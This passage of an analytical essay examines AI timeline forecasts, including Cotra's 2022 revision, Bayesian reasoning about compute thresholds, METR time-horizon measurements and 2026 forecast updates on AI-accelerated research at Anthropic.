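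The example can represent this disagreement by varying how many of the 20 points below 1e28 come from the new idea and how many from scaling. If 16 come from the new idea and 4 from scaling, learning that scaling works by 1e35 raises the 20% to about 22%. If the split is reversed, it rises to about 27%. The critic concluded that low thresholds should gain some probability, but less than their proportional share.

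Kokotajlo also argued that someone who gives 80% to 1e35 FLOP being enough should put more probability on the low end, with at least 50% for 1e32 and 25% for 1e29, because a steeper rise would imply too much knowledge of exactly where the threshold lies. Another commenter defended a sharp change around 1e35, arguing that if none of the five projects worked with that much compute, something fundamental would be missing and ten times more would hardly help. That is a good reason to give 1e36 little probability, but a weaker reason to give 1e34 a lot, since failure at 1e34 would already suggest that something was missing.

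The five projects give little support to thresholds near 1e29 FLOP. Kokotajlo allowed OmegaStar ten times that amount for learning StarCraft alone, and training the language model in Amp(GPT-7) would take about 100,000 times as much. With 1e29 FLOP, Crystal Nights would have to be a trillion times more efficient than evolution, instead of a million. Kokotajlo conceded that his choice of twelve orders of magnitude over six might look like evidence that six would not be enough. But he chose twelve partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI that somebody might soon be able to afford.

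A forecaster persuaded by the projects should therefore add the most probability to thresholds just below 1e35. How much to add near 1e28 depends on why the forecaster thought those thresholds possible, which a single curve does not show. Keeping a separate estimate for each route also helps the forecaster handle failures, because a disappointing model is evidence only about the route its developer took.

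## Cotra's 2022 revision and its reasons

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She had done most of the work on her first forecast between May 2019, three months after OpenAI released GPT-2, and July 2020, shortly after GPT-3 came out. The revision, published on 3 August 2022, reflects about two years of new models and further thought. She described the changes in her view as fairly gradual and wrote them down partly because people had asked for her current view.

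### The forecast before and after

| Probability of transformative AI | Date in the 2020 forecast | Date in the 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | not stated | 2036 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

The later dates moved furthest, so the forecast became narrower as well as earlier. The probability takes 32 years to rise from 10% to 60% in the old forecast and 24 years in the new one. Cotra expected the new numbers to be volatile, as the old ones had been. In 2020, Cotra would have given meaningfully different answers on a different day or with a different framing.

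Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the new median the same day in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. One reader asked him to add the 15% chance of TAI by 2030 to the title, in case people thought they were safe until 2040.

The year 2036 appears in both forecasts because Karnofsky had claimed in 2016 that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Cotra's probability for that date rose from 15% to 35%. She expressed the change as a Bayes factor by dividing the new odds by the old:

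$$\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.15/0.85} \approx 3.05$$

This means that everything Cotra had observed and worked out since 2020 was, in her judgement, about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in a world where it doesn't. For arrival by 2050, the factor is only 1.5. She calculated both factors from probabilities she had already chosen, so they measure how much she changed her forecast and give no independent support for the change. They also mix evidence with reflection. A forecaster can ask how likely an observation, such as a surprisingly good model, was under each threshold, but it's much less clear how to ask that about the realisation that an easier target would be enough.

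Cotra took the 20 percentage points she added before 2036 equally from the years 2036 to 2050, which fell from 35% to 25%, and from everything after 2050, which fell from 50% to 40%. Because the middle period lost proportionally more, the chance that transformative AI will take until after 2050, if it has not arrived by 2036, rose slightly from 59% to 62%. Cotra explained in a footnote that if most of the models behind her early dates proved wrong, she would fall back on simple priors, and her probability would then climb very slowly.

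### What each reason changed

Cotra gave seven main reasons for an earlier date, roughly in order of importance.

| Reason | What it changed |
|---|---|
| 1. Automating AI research would be enough | The definition of the target, and through it the threshold |
| 2. The first transformative models need not learn new skills efficiently | The threshold distribution |
| 3. Scaled-up language models deserve their own anchor | The threshold distribution |
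| 4. Spending and research respond to progress | The growth of available compute |
| 5. Deep learning continued to scale | The threshold distribution, modestly |
| 6. Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected | The threshold distribution, by an uncertain amount |
| 7. A dollar bought almost ten times more computation in 2020 than she had assumed | The starting level of available compute |

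The first three reasons come mostly from rethinking what a transformative model would have to do, and Cotra could have given any of them in 2020. She credited conversations with other AI forecasters, including Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Kokotajlo. The fifth and sixth reasons are results from new models. Larger models therefore explain only a small part of the revision, and most of it comes from changes in what Cotra was trying to forecast and how.

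### A lower bar

Cotra still cared about the same effect, which she had described to Filan as economic growth ten times faster than today's, but she changed her view of what kind of model would cause it. In 2020 she imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research and engineering, provided that this made AI progress many times faster. The resulting better AI could then automate science, and explosive growth would follow almost as quickly.

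In Cotra's deliberately simple example, human researchers are ten years away from knowing how to train a model that can do science. If they suddenly get models that make their field progress ten times faster, they are only one year away.

A model that automates one field can probably be smaller than one that automates all of them. AI research also suits training with relatively little compute because there is plenty of data to learn from, including code published online, companies' private code, records of what engineers type, and exercises written for the purpose. Most of the reasoning behind a program is in some sense visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. Researchers also have a well-defined set of small changes to try, such as tweaks to a network's design or training procedure, so a model could make some progress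 by brute-force search.

This reason lowers the estimated threshold by changing the target. It is not evidence that the old target, a model that does nearly all remote work, takes less compute to train. The forecast date for that model should still move earlier, because automated AI research would make effective compute grow faster in the meantime.

One reader accepted that automated research might lead to explosive progress but did not see why it was likely. To this reader, brute-force search seemed suited to finding small tweaks, which would have to improve efficiency at least tenfold to make models with longer horizons feasible. The reader thought inventing a much better learning algorithm seemed more like the open-ended problems of other sciences.

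Another reader was surprised that Cotra didn't expect the discovery of a "deep core of intelligence" to cause a sudden jump in ability, since the ability to automate AI research seemed to be a central example of such a core. Cotra replied that coding models already automated a few parts of a researcher's work and that later models would automate more. She thought this expansion might be rapid, but she did not expect a long quiet period before something "snaps into place". If she is right, forecasters should see AI doing a growing share of AI research before any model reaches the threshold.

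### Shorter horizons and the "GPT-N" anchor

Cotra's main reason for long effective horizons in 2020 was that a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. To train that ability directly, which researchers call meta-learning, a developer would have a model learn many unfamiliar skills, such as a hard video game or a new kind of mathematics. Each skill is one data point, so without shortcuts a data point takes about as long as a person needs to learn the skill. This had raised her median horizon to several subjective hours.

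By 2022 Cotra had seen little evidence that developers could train this ability with less compute than she had thought. Language models can pick up a pattern from a couple of examples, such as English sentences followed by their French translations. But a bilingual person would understand that pattern at once, so the horizon is only the time it takes to read the text.

Some people also cited EfficientZero, a program that learned video games from about two hours of play each. Cotra answered that it used those hours to learn how each game works, for example that touching an enemy is fatal, and that a person figures this out in 15 to 60 seconds. One reader thought the comparison was unfair because people already have years of experience with objects that move and collide. Cotra would have counted as evidence a model that trained on many games and then learned to play a new one decently within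 a few hours, or one that became good at language from only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

Cotra changed her mind about whether the first transformative models need this ability. If they only have to speed up AI research, they can be inefficient learners that do work similar to their training tasks. They could then help develop more efficient learners.

The compute requirement in Cotra's formula is proportional to the horizon, so a forecaster who shortens the horizon from three hours to 32 seconds cuts the requirement by a factor of about 340, or two and a half orders of magnitude. That brings the forecast date forward by about six years at the growth in effective compute that Cotra assumed in 2020.

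Cotra's third reason was that she now gave significant weight to a separate "GPT-N" anchor, the compute needed to scale language models up to roughly the size of a brain. GPT-3's horizon is about one second, at the very bottom of the range for the original short-horizon anchor, which had a mean of about 32 seconds. Under the GPT-N anchor, developers could add reinforcement learning to text prediction, as long as the reinforcement learning needed many orders of magnitude less data. She thought this was the most likely way for the anchor to prove correct.

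Reducing the horizon from 32 seconds to one, with everything else unchanged, lowers the short-horizon median from 1e31 FLOP to about 3e29. If algorithms have improved 3x a year, a 2026 model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 is near the middle of this anchor. Models of that size are a far more direct test of this anchor than of the medium-horizon anchor, which is five orders of magnitude higher.

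There may not be enough text for such a model. A reader noted that the median data requirement in the 2020 report was 22 trillion data points, while one estimate of the public text available for training was about 3.2 trillion tokens, a seventh as much. Audio, video and private text could fill some of the gap. Another reader expected researchers to find much more data-efficient methods within two years, and said they would be surprised if data still seemed such a pressing limit in 2025.

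### Spending and research that respond to progress

In 2020 Cotra forecast algorithms, hardware and spending by extending simple trends that she had not thought much about. Her fourth reason for the revision was that these trends depend on investment. If AI products become lucrative before AI is transformative, companies will probably put more money into hardware and software research than the old trend implies, so both should improve faster. AI systems might also do part of the research themselves, adding more effort than companies could get by hiring people. Cotra credited Shulman with raising the point and Davidson with developing it in more detail.

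Cotra's seven reasons do not include evidence that algorithms had already been improving faster than she had assumed. A reader asked about this after hearing that newer data showed efficiency doubling every year instead of every two and a half years. Astral Codex Ten later identified her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress as her main error. Her fourth reason could have led her to assume faster progress in the future, but it does not correct the rate she had started from.

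### Results from new models

Cotra had already put an 80% probability on scaled-up versions of 2020 methods being enough for transformative AI. Deep learning could have stalled over the next two years but didn't. Because she had expected progress to continue, seeing it do so raised her confidence only modestly.

An example with invented numbers shows why that is reasonable. Suppose she had thought there was a 10% chance of hitting an obvious wall by 2022, and that hitting one would have lowered her probability from 80% to 40%. Not hitting one should then raise it to only about 84%.

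The benchmark results were more surprising. On MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students, forecasters had predicted in 2021 that the best score by mid-2022 would be about 13%, but Google's Minerva reached about 50%. On MMLU, the broad test of exam questions, they had predicted about 57%, but DeepMind's Chinchilla scored over 67%. Cotra counted these results as some evidence for an earlier date, though she was unsure how much and thought they might deserve more weight than she gave them.

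Cotra's method was so tied to estimates of brain computation that it implied little about individual results, so she had not followed them closely. To predict how well a model of a given size would write code, she would have had to ask how well a mouse could do it if people had bred mice for coding over thousands of years. A forecaster therefore can't use the anchors to work out how likely a benchmark score is under each threshold. Her method did imply one near-term prediction, that nobody would soon find a way to do meta-learning with little compute, and by her account nobody had.

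### Compute as a limit on AI research

One commenter used the MATH and MMLU results to argue against Cotra's first reason. Automating researchers' work would not make computers faster, so it could make AI progress many times faster only if human labour is what limits research, and by a large factor. The commenter argued that compute limits even many small experiments, and especially the research that sets new records. The MATH and MMLU records came from fairly simple and mostly familiar techniques combined with massive compute.

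Minerva's score fits this description well. Minerva is a version of Google's language model PaLM with further training on mathematical text. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* reports that a smaller Minerva with 62 billion parameters solved about 28% of the MATH problems with a single answer. It solved about 43% when the researchers generated many answers and took the most common, a simple idea that uses a lot of computation. Making the model 8.7 times larger added another seven points.

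But some of the gains in the same analysis depend more on better methods than on larger budgets. PaLM had too little training data for its size, and correcting that at the same budget might add about four points. The smaller Minerva produced a correct solution within 256 attempts at least 68% of the time, so a perfect way of choosing among its answers would raise its score from 43% to at least 68%. Chinchilla used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and beat it by more than seven points on MMLU. However, DeepMind trained over 400 models to find out how to do that, so the commenter could fairly reply that finding better methods also takes compute.

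Another commenter, writing below *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, compared MMLU errors with training compute. The error rate was 30% for GPT-3.5 at 3e23 FLOP and 13.6% for GPT-4 at 1.7e25, so it more than halved while compute grew 55-fold. These figures don't establish a steady return on compute, because 3e23 FLOP is the figure for the original GPT-3, which got only about 44% of the questions right, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5. Most of that 26-point gain probably came from better training methods.

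The objection makes a large difference to Cotra's example of ten years shrinking to one. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace, and the ten years would become five. A tenfold speed-up requires waiting to take up no more than a tenth of the time, unless the automated researchers also choose better experiments and so need fewer of them.

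The first commenter agreed that labour limits work on making computers faster, including chip design and specialised algorithms for very large training runs. But this work is a narrower field than AI research, and companies keep much of it secret, so a model would have less data to learn from. Cotra's argument about plentiful data is therefore weaker in the area where automation might help most.

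### Computation per dollar

Cotra's seventh reason corrects a number. She had estimated that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020. That figure assumed a chip that a better one was about to replace, rental prices higher than large companies pay, and training runs that use only about a third of a chip's capacity. The corrections multiply to

$$2.5 \times 2.5 \times 1.5 \approx 9.4$$

Cotra kept her assumption that computation per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, so this is a one-time increase. At the growth rates she had assumed, every threshold becomes affordable about two and a half years sooner. That is a quarter of the ten-year change in her median, and it comes from the reason she ranked last. She called the evidence from continued scaling modest, so her ranking can only be a rough guide to how many years each reason contributed.

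The correction also slightly strengthens Cotra's market argument against low thresholds. If a million dollars bought nearly 1e24 FLOP instead of 1e23, the argument rules out thresholds almost another order of magnitude higher. This further reduces the lifetime anchor's already small probability.

### Reasons for a later date

Cotra thought the reasons for a later date were much weaker. One was the Chinchilla result, which implies that a model of a given size needs more training data and could cancel most of the correction to the price of computation. A reader found it strange that learning to train models more efficiently should delay a forecast, and thought this made sense only for someone who relied heavily on the anchors instead of treating them as a rough starting point.

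Cotra was also somewhat surprised that companies had not done more with language models. She had expected products such as personal assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, or coding assistants that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. Either the models were less impressive than she had thought, which would suggest a higher threshold, or turning a capable model into economic impact was harder than she had thought. A reader offered a third explanation, that large companies were holding models back for fear of causing harm and bad publicity. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later, so the lack of products in August 2022 was poor evidence about what the models could do.

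Even after the revision, Cotra expected transformative AI to be expensive. She thought there was about a 15% chance that training it would cost less than $10 billion, and a similar chance that its developer would be a company worth less than 2% as much as the biggest technology companies.

Another reader thought Cotra had left out regulation, which might be the largest cause of delay. Governments regulate nuclear power and human cloning tightly, and they could control AI through chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Cotra's 2020 report had not tried to model outside events that stop AI research. The reader accepted that a forecast can assume no coordinated slowdown, as long as the forecaster makes that clear, but thought such a forecast would look bad in hindsight if regulation delayed AI by 20 years. Someone else answered that governments would react too late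 or would want the technology for themselves. Such regulation would slow the growth of compute without changing how much is needed for transformative AI.

### Uneven yearly probabilities

Several readers worked out what the new dates imply for each year.

| Period | Probability in the period | Average per year | Yearly chance if TAI has not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2026 | 10% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
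| 2026 to 2030 | 5% | 1.25% | 1.4% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20% | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15% | 3.75% | 6.3% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10% | 1% | 2.2% |

The yearly probability halves after 2026 and then more than doubles. One reader suggested lowering the probability by 2026 from 10% to 5%, which makes the yearly figures rise steadily until 2040. Another suggested keeping the 10% but moving its date to 2027 or 2028. Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit too high and was tempted to move the date as suggested, but said that such intuitions were likely to change from day to day. A third reader thought a higher yearly probability before 2026 could make sense, since several trends in compute growth might reach their limits by then.

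The fall in yearly probability after 2040 drew more criticism. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, Cotra's figures give it a 20% chance in the following decade, and one reader expected to give a much higher figure. Cotra replied that a short period of high yearly probability was not necessarily a mistake, because the probability of success would build up quickly while spending on large models grew fast from a low base. Developers could not sustain that growth indefinitely without producing transformative AI. By the 2040s or 2050s they would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training, and further increases would be hard. The reader agreed that growth would slow but pointed out that nobody knows when, so a forecaster should spread the slowdown over many years, and the yearly probability would then decline gradually.

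A slowdown in spending also doesn't seem to be enough to explain the whole drop. On Cotra's 2020 assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.5x a year while spending is rising. If spending stopped growing, cheaper computation and better algorithms would still increase it by about 1.7x a year, which is about 60% as fast on a logarithmic scale. If the threshold is equally likely to lie in each order of magnitude, the yearly probability should fall from 3.75% to about 2.3%, but in Cotra's figures it falls to 1%. For it to fall that far, hardware and algorithms would also have to improve more slowly, or the threshold would have to be less likely to lie in the orders of magnitude that developers reach after 2040 than in the earlier ones.

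## What unexpected capabilities say about the threshold

Disappointing models shift a forecaster's probability distribution over the threshold upward. To shift it downward, the forecaster has to see a model do something that would have been unlikely if the threshold were high. Judging what would have been unlikely requires predicting, for each possible threshold, what a model of a given size should be able to do. By definition, a model past the threshold should be transformative, but the definition doesn't specify what a model trained with a hundredth or a millionth of that compute should be able to do.

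### Two thresholds and one surprising result

Suppose a forecaster considers only two thresholds, 1e29 FLOP (20% likely) and 1e33 FLOP (80% likely). A company trains a model with 1e27 FLOP, and it completes programming projects that take a skilled engineer a day. The forecaster had given a model two orders of magnitude short of the threshold a 30% chance of doing this, and a model six orders of magnitude short only a 5% chance.

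The overall chance that the model would succeed at the projects was 0.2 × 30% plus 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. Six of those ten percentage points came from the case where the threshold is low, so the probability of a low threshold rises from 20% to 60%. If the model had failed, that probability would have fallen to about 16%.

Suppose instead that the forecaster had given the result a 10% chance under both thresholds. The result is just as surprising as before, but the low threshold contributes only two of the ten percentage points, so its probability stays at 20%. The forecaster might hold this view because code is plentiful and easy to check, so language models would learn to program well however far they were from transforming the economy.

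Surprise alone is no reason to lower an estimate of the threshold. Cotra's anchors gave no likelihoods for the MATH and MMLU scores that beat forecasts in 2022, so she could not work out how much those scores should change her estimate.

### Comparing models with insects

Cotra made one rough check of this kind in 2020. Her formula ties a model's abilities to those of a brain of similar size, so it implies which animals the models of the time should have resembled. She reasoned that if transformative AI needed about ten orders of magnitude more compute than she had estimated, those models should have been far less capable than even a fruit fly, whose brain is 100 times smaller than a bee's. If it needed ten orders of magnitude less, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds. Neither seemed true, so she thought it fairly unlikely that her estimate was off by several orders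 of magnitude.

A reader asked whether this check already assumed a particular relationship between the number of neurons in a brain and the computation needed to train an equivalent network. It does. The check uses the report's scaling assumptions and tests only whether the required model size could be badly wrong.

Under those assumptions, training compute grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.8, so an error of ten orders of magnitude in compute means a model about 360,000 times too large or too small. Even a crude comparison with animals should reveal a mismatch that big. But the error could instead be in the effective horizon length, which spans nine orders of magnitude in Cotra's anchors. The comparison might not reveal that error, because a model could match a bee at short tasks whether training a transformative model requires feedback every second or every decade. The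 comparison is also poor at detecting errors of two or three orders of magnitude, which would be enough to move her forecast by five to eight years.

### Three readings of GPT-4

In November 2023, Habryka moderated *AI Timelines*, a written debate between Cotra, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI. They had seen the same models, but Cotra's median estimate of the time until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years, Kokotajlo's was 4 and Erdil's was 40.

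Kokotajlo thought GPT-4 was already good at programming and doubted that a system able to replace a remote OpenAI engineer would need four more orders of magnitude of training compute. Cotra found four orders plausible because that was less than two GPT generations. She had also repeatedly overestimated how well impressive abilities in the lab would turn into economic value. Kokotajlo replied that the slow arrival of products was evidence about how long they take to build, and that the models might still be capable enough.

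They also disagreed about how much of the training has to use long tasks. Kokotajlo suggested that a model trained to predict the next moment on 100 trillion data points might need only another 100 million tasks of a million seconds each. If a moment lasts about a second, the two parts take the same subjective time, so adding the long tasks doubles the compute. If all 100 trillion data points were million-second tasks, training would take a million times as much compute as next-moment prediction alone.

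Erdil gave even odds that in 30 years he would think compute-based models had captured most of what mattered. If they had, he would roughly agree with Cotra; otherwise, he expected transformative AI to take far longer. He did not think GPT-4's abilities settled the question, because he expected more compute to make models more interesting even if scaling never led to human-level AI. The result was therefore about equally likely under both hypotheses. He was also struck by reports that GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe, which suggested weaknesses he did not understand.

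Kokotajlo then proposed a test. He described a series of events leading to superintelligence in 2026, and each participant estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 after each stage.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A larger model than GPT-4 can operate a computer (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
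| 2. It becomes a popular general-purpose assistant (late 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A larger model plays some games decently on the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat a model as a coworker, and AI researchers reportedly work twice as fast (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. A model does basically all the AI research at its developer (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |
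| 6. Superintelligence arrives (late 2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Turning the probabilities into odds separates what they believed beforehand from how they read the evidence. The first four stages multiply Kokotajlo's odds by 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by nearly 7. These factors are close, considering that their starting odds were 1:1, 1:4 and about 1:16. Most of the disagreement up to that point comes from what they believed before the scenario began. (They answered quickly and found the stages ambiguous, so the exact factors mean little.)

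At the fifth stage, Erdil's odds rise by a factor of 44, while the others' roughly double. He took "doing all the work" to mean that the model could run the whole laboratory, which would already make it AGI. He said that if the model could automate research but none of the laboratory's other work, he might raise his probability only slightly or not at all.

Cotra also asked Erdil about a model that could quickly learn an unfamiliar kind of video game. In 2022, she had noted the lack of such evidence of efficient learning. Erdil said that seeing such a model would move him substantially towards her view. It would move Cotra towards Kokotajlo's view, because one of her reasons for expecting a higher compute requirement was that models were bad at learning unfamiliar things. Kokotajlo did not consider this ability crucial, since he expected the first transformative systems not to need it.

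In later comments, Cotra said she had moved her forecast substantially earlier. She had funded benchmarks of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and had expected models to master them in two to three years. Models were on course to do so in one to one and a half years. But the AI personal assistants she had expected were still not useful to her, which she counted as evidence for a later date. She said that if useful assistants had also arrived, her forecast would have matched Kokotajlo's.

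Erdil shortened his median timeline from 40 years to 30. AI revenue and mathematical ability had grown faster than he expected, but the ability to stay coherent over long tasks had not. Even without transformative AI, he had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within about five years and AI companies to earn around $30 billion a year within ten. Seeing such results early is therefore weaker evidence of a low threshold than of faster progress, because he had predicted them even with a high threshold.

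### Task length as a threshold

Since 2025 many forecasters have expressed the requirement as the length of task an AI system must be able to complete. This lets them check their forecasts against intermediate results. The measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%.

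METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for the next leader, Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, which matters little to a forecast.

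A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and METR can score those tasks automatically, so the model can't necessarily replace a person for 12 hours. Kokotajlo raised a similar caveat in the comments on *AI Timelines*. He would have preferred a measure of the task length at which AI does as well as people.

METR's horizon also differs from Cotra's effective horizon length, which, despite the similar name, is about how often a model needs feedback in training. Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's short-horizon ("seconds") anchor is ruled out because models can now do most tasks that take people seconds. But a model that mostly learned by predicting the next word and can now complete tasks lasting hours is, if anything, evidence for that anchor. The anchor could be ruled out if a model trained with enough compute, around 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, still isn't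 transformative.

Forecasters can use time horizons properly by saying in advance what each view predicts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was less than half that. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record, so he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not much faster. This result should lower expectations of progress for someone who had predicted eight hours and raise them slightly for someone who had predicted that the old rate would continue. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticises Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI for lacking intermediate predictions of this kind.

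### A lower requirement and a faster trend

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Kokotajlo that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has based its forecasts largely on METR's horizons. It forecasts a milestone called the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

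He now thought models were approaching the threshold faster, with the horizon doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, because METR's new measurements showed a faster trend and the latest models had continued it. He separately lowered the threshold itself, cutting the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

To estimate how much each matters, suppose for simplicity that the best model in early 2026 has an 80% horizon of one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours, and the doubling time stays constant.

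| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 year | 60 months | 44 months |

Together the changes bring the date forward by 25 months. Most of that comes from the faster trend, since the lower requirement accounts for only six to nine months, depending on which change is applied first. The group's own model gives earlier dates, partly because the horizon can grow faster than exponentially and AI speeds up its own development. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, shortened his doubling time to 4.5 months, and the update reports no cut in his requirement. His median still moved by about as much, from early 2032 to mid-2030.

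Kokotajlo used Opus 4.6 for both of his changes, as a data point on the trend and as the reason to lower the requirement. This is legitimate if the model was more useful than its measured horizon suggested, because a shorter horizon would then be enough for the same practical ability. But if he was impressed by the same long tasks that gave the model its high horizon, he counted them twice. His update doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

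The AI Futures Project has since become less confident that the threshold can be a task length. In August 2026 it wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would correspond to one. It added two other ways to set the effective compute required, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers).

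Its simplest uplift model assumes that the gain above 1x keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

The requirement is less uncertain than before, but the starting point is harder to measure. A METR study found uplifts of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought developers who benefited most from AI had been less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported 4x in an April survey. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the wait is 33 months starting from 1.2x and 13 months starting from 4x.

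The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This agreement provides limited support, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### The November 2026 revision

The most recent large revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, based on an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.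 METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November.

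The model simulates many futures, each with its own values for quantities such as the effective compute that automation requires. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures that matched METR's finding, much as truncation keeps only the thresholds above a tested level. Here the filtering lowers the estimated requirement, because full automation tends to be close in futures where AI already speeds up research a lot. The forecaster can calculate the update because the model predicts an intermediate result for every set of values.

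After the filtering, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. At this milestone, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without it. The date was later when the futures also had to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, because that figure implied slower growth than most of the surviving futures had. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters in the group now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

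Filtering works poorly when so few futures survive, because a result that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in a model that gave the result a 4% chance, and thought the chance was 40% if the model was wrong. After seeing the result, the forecaster should think the model is slightly more likely wrong than right. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. The date they got by filtering depends on the part of the model they had least reason to trust.

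The finding itself is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models. If 80% of a 1.4x acceleration came from AI, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.3x. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, so a speed-up at the top of that range would hardly have been a surprise.

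Outsiders can't check which figure is better, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, was among those most alarmed by the findings, but she agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

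Others made smaller revisions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also argues that much of the revision should have come earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. A forecaster who believed them should have expected a report like METR's and learned little from it.

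### When benchmark gains don't carry over

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can score, and developers can train models on similar tasks. Much real research has no clear right answer, depends on unwritten context, or takes months to judge. A model could therefore improve quickly on benchmarks while remaining far from the threshold for automating research. METR acknowledged that this applies to its own report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

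The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks this problem undermines the horizon-based forecasts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on how employees use AI, and finds that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend predicted.

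The size of the gap matters less to a forecast than whether it is growing. If a model's horizon in real work is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, an automated coder needs a METR horizon ten times longer, which takes 3.3 extra doublings, or 13 months at Kokotajlo's rate. If the real-work horizon instead doubles every eight months while METR's doubles every four, the 44 months in the simplified calculation become 88.

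Naam's evidence is closer than a benchmark to the work that forecasters care about, but four months is a short period for measuring a growth rate. Employees may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would make the horizon appear to grow more slowly. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures, so his findings about OpenAI and METR's about Anthropic could both be right.

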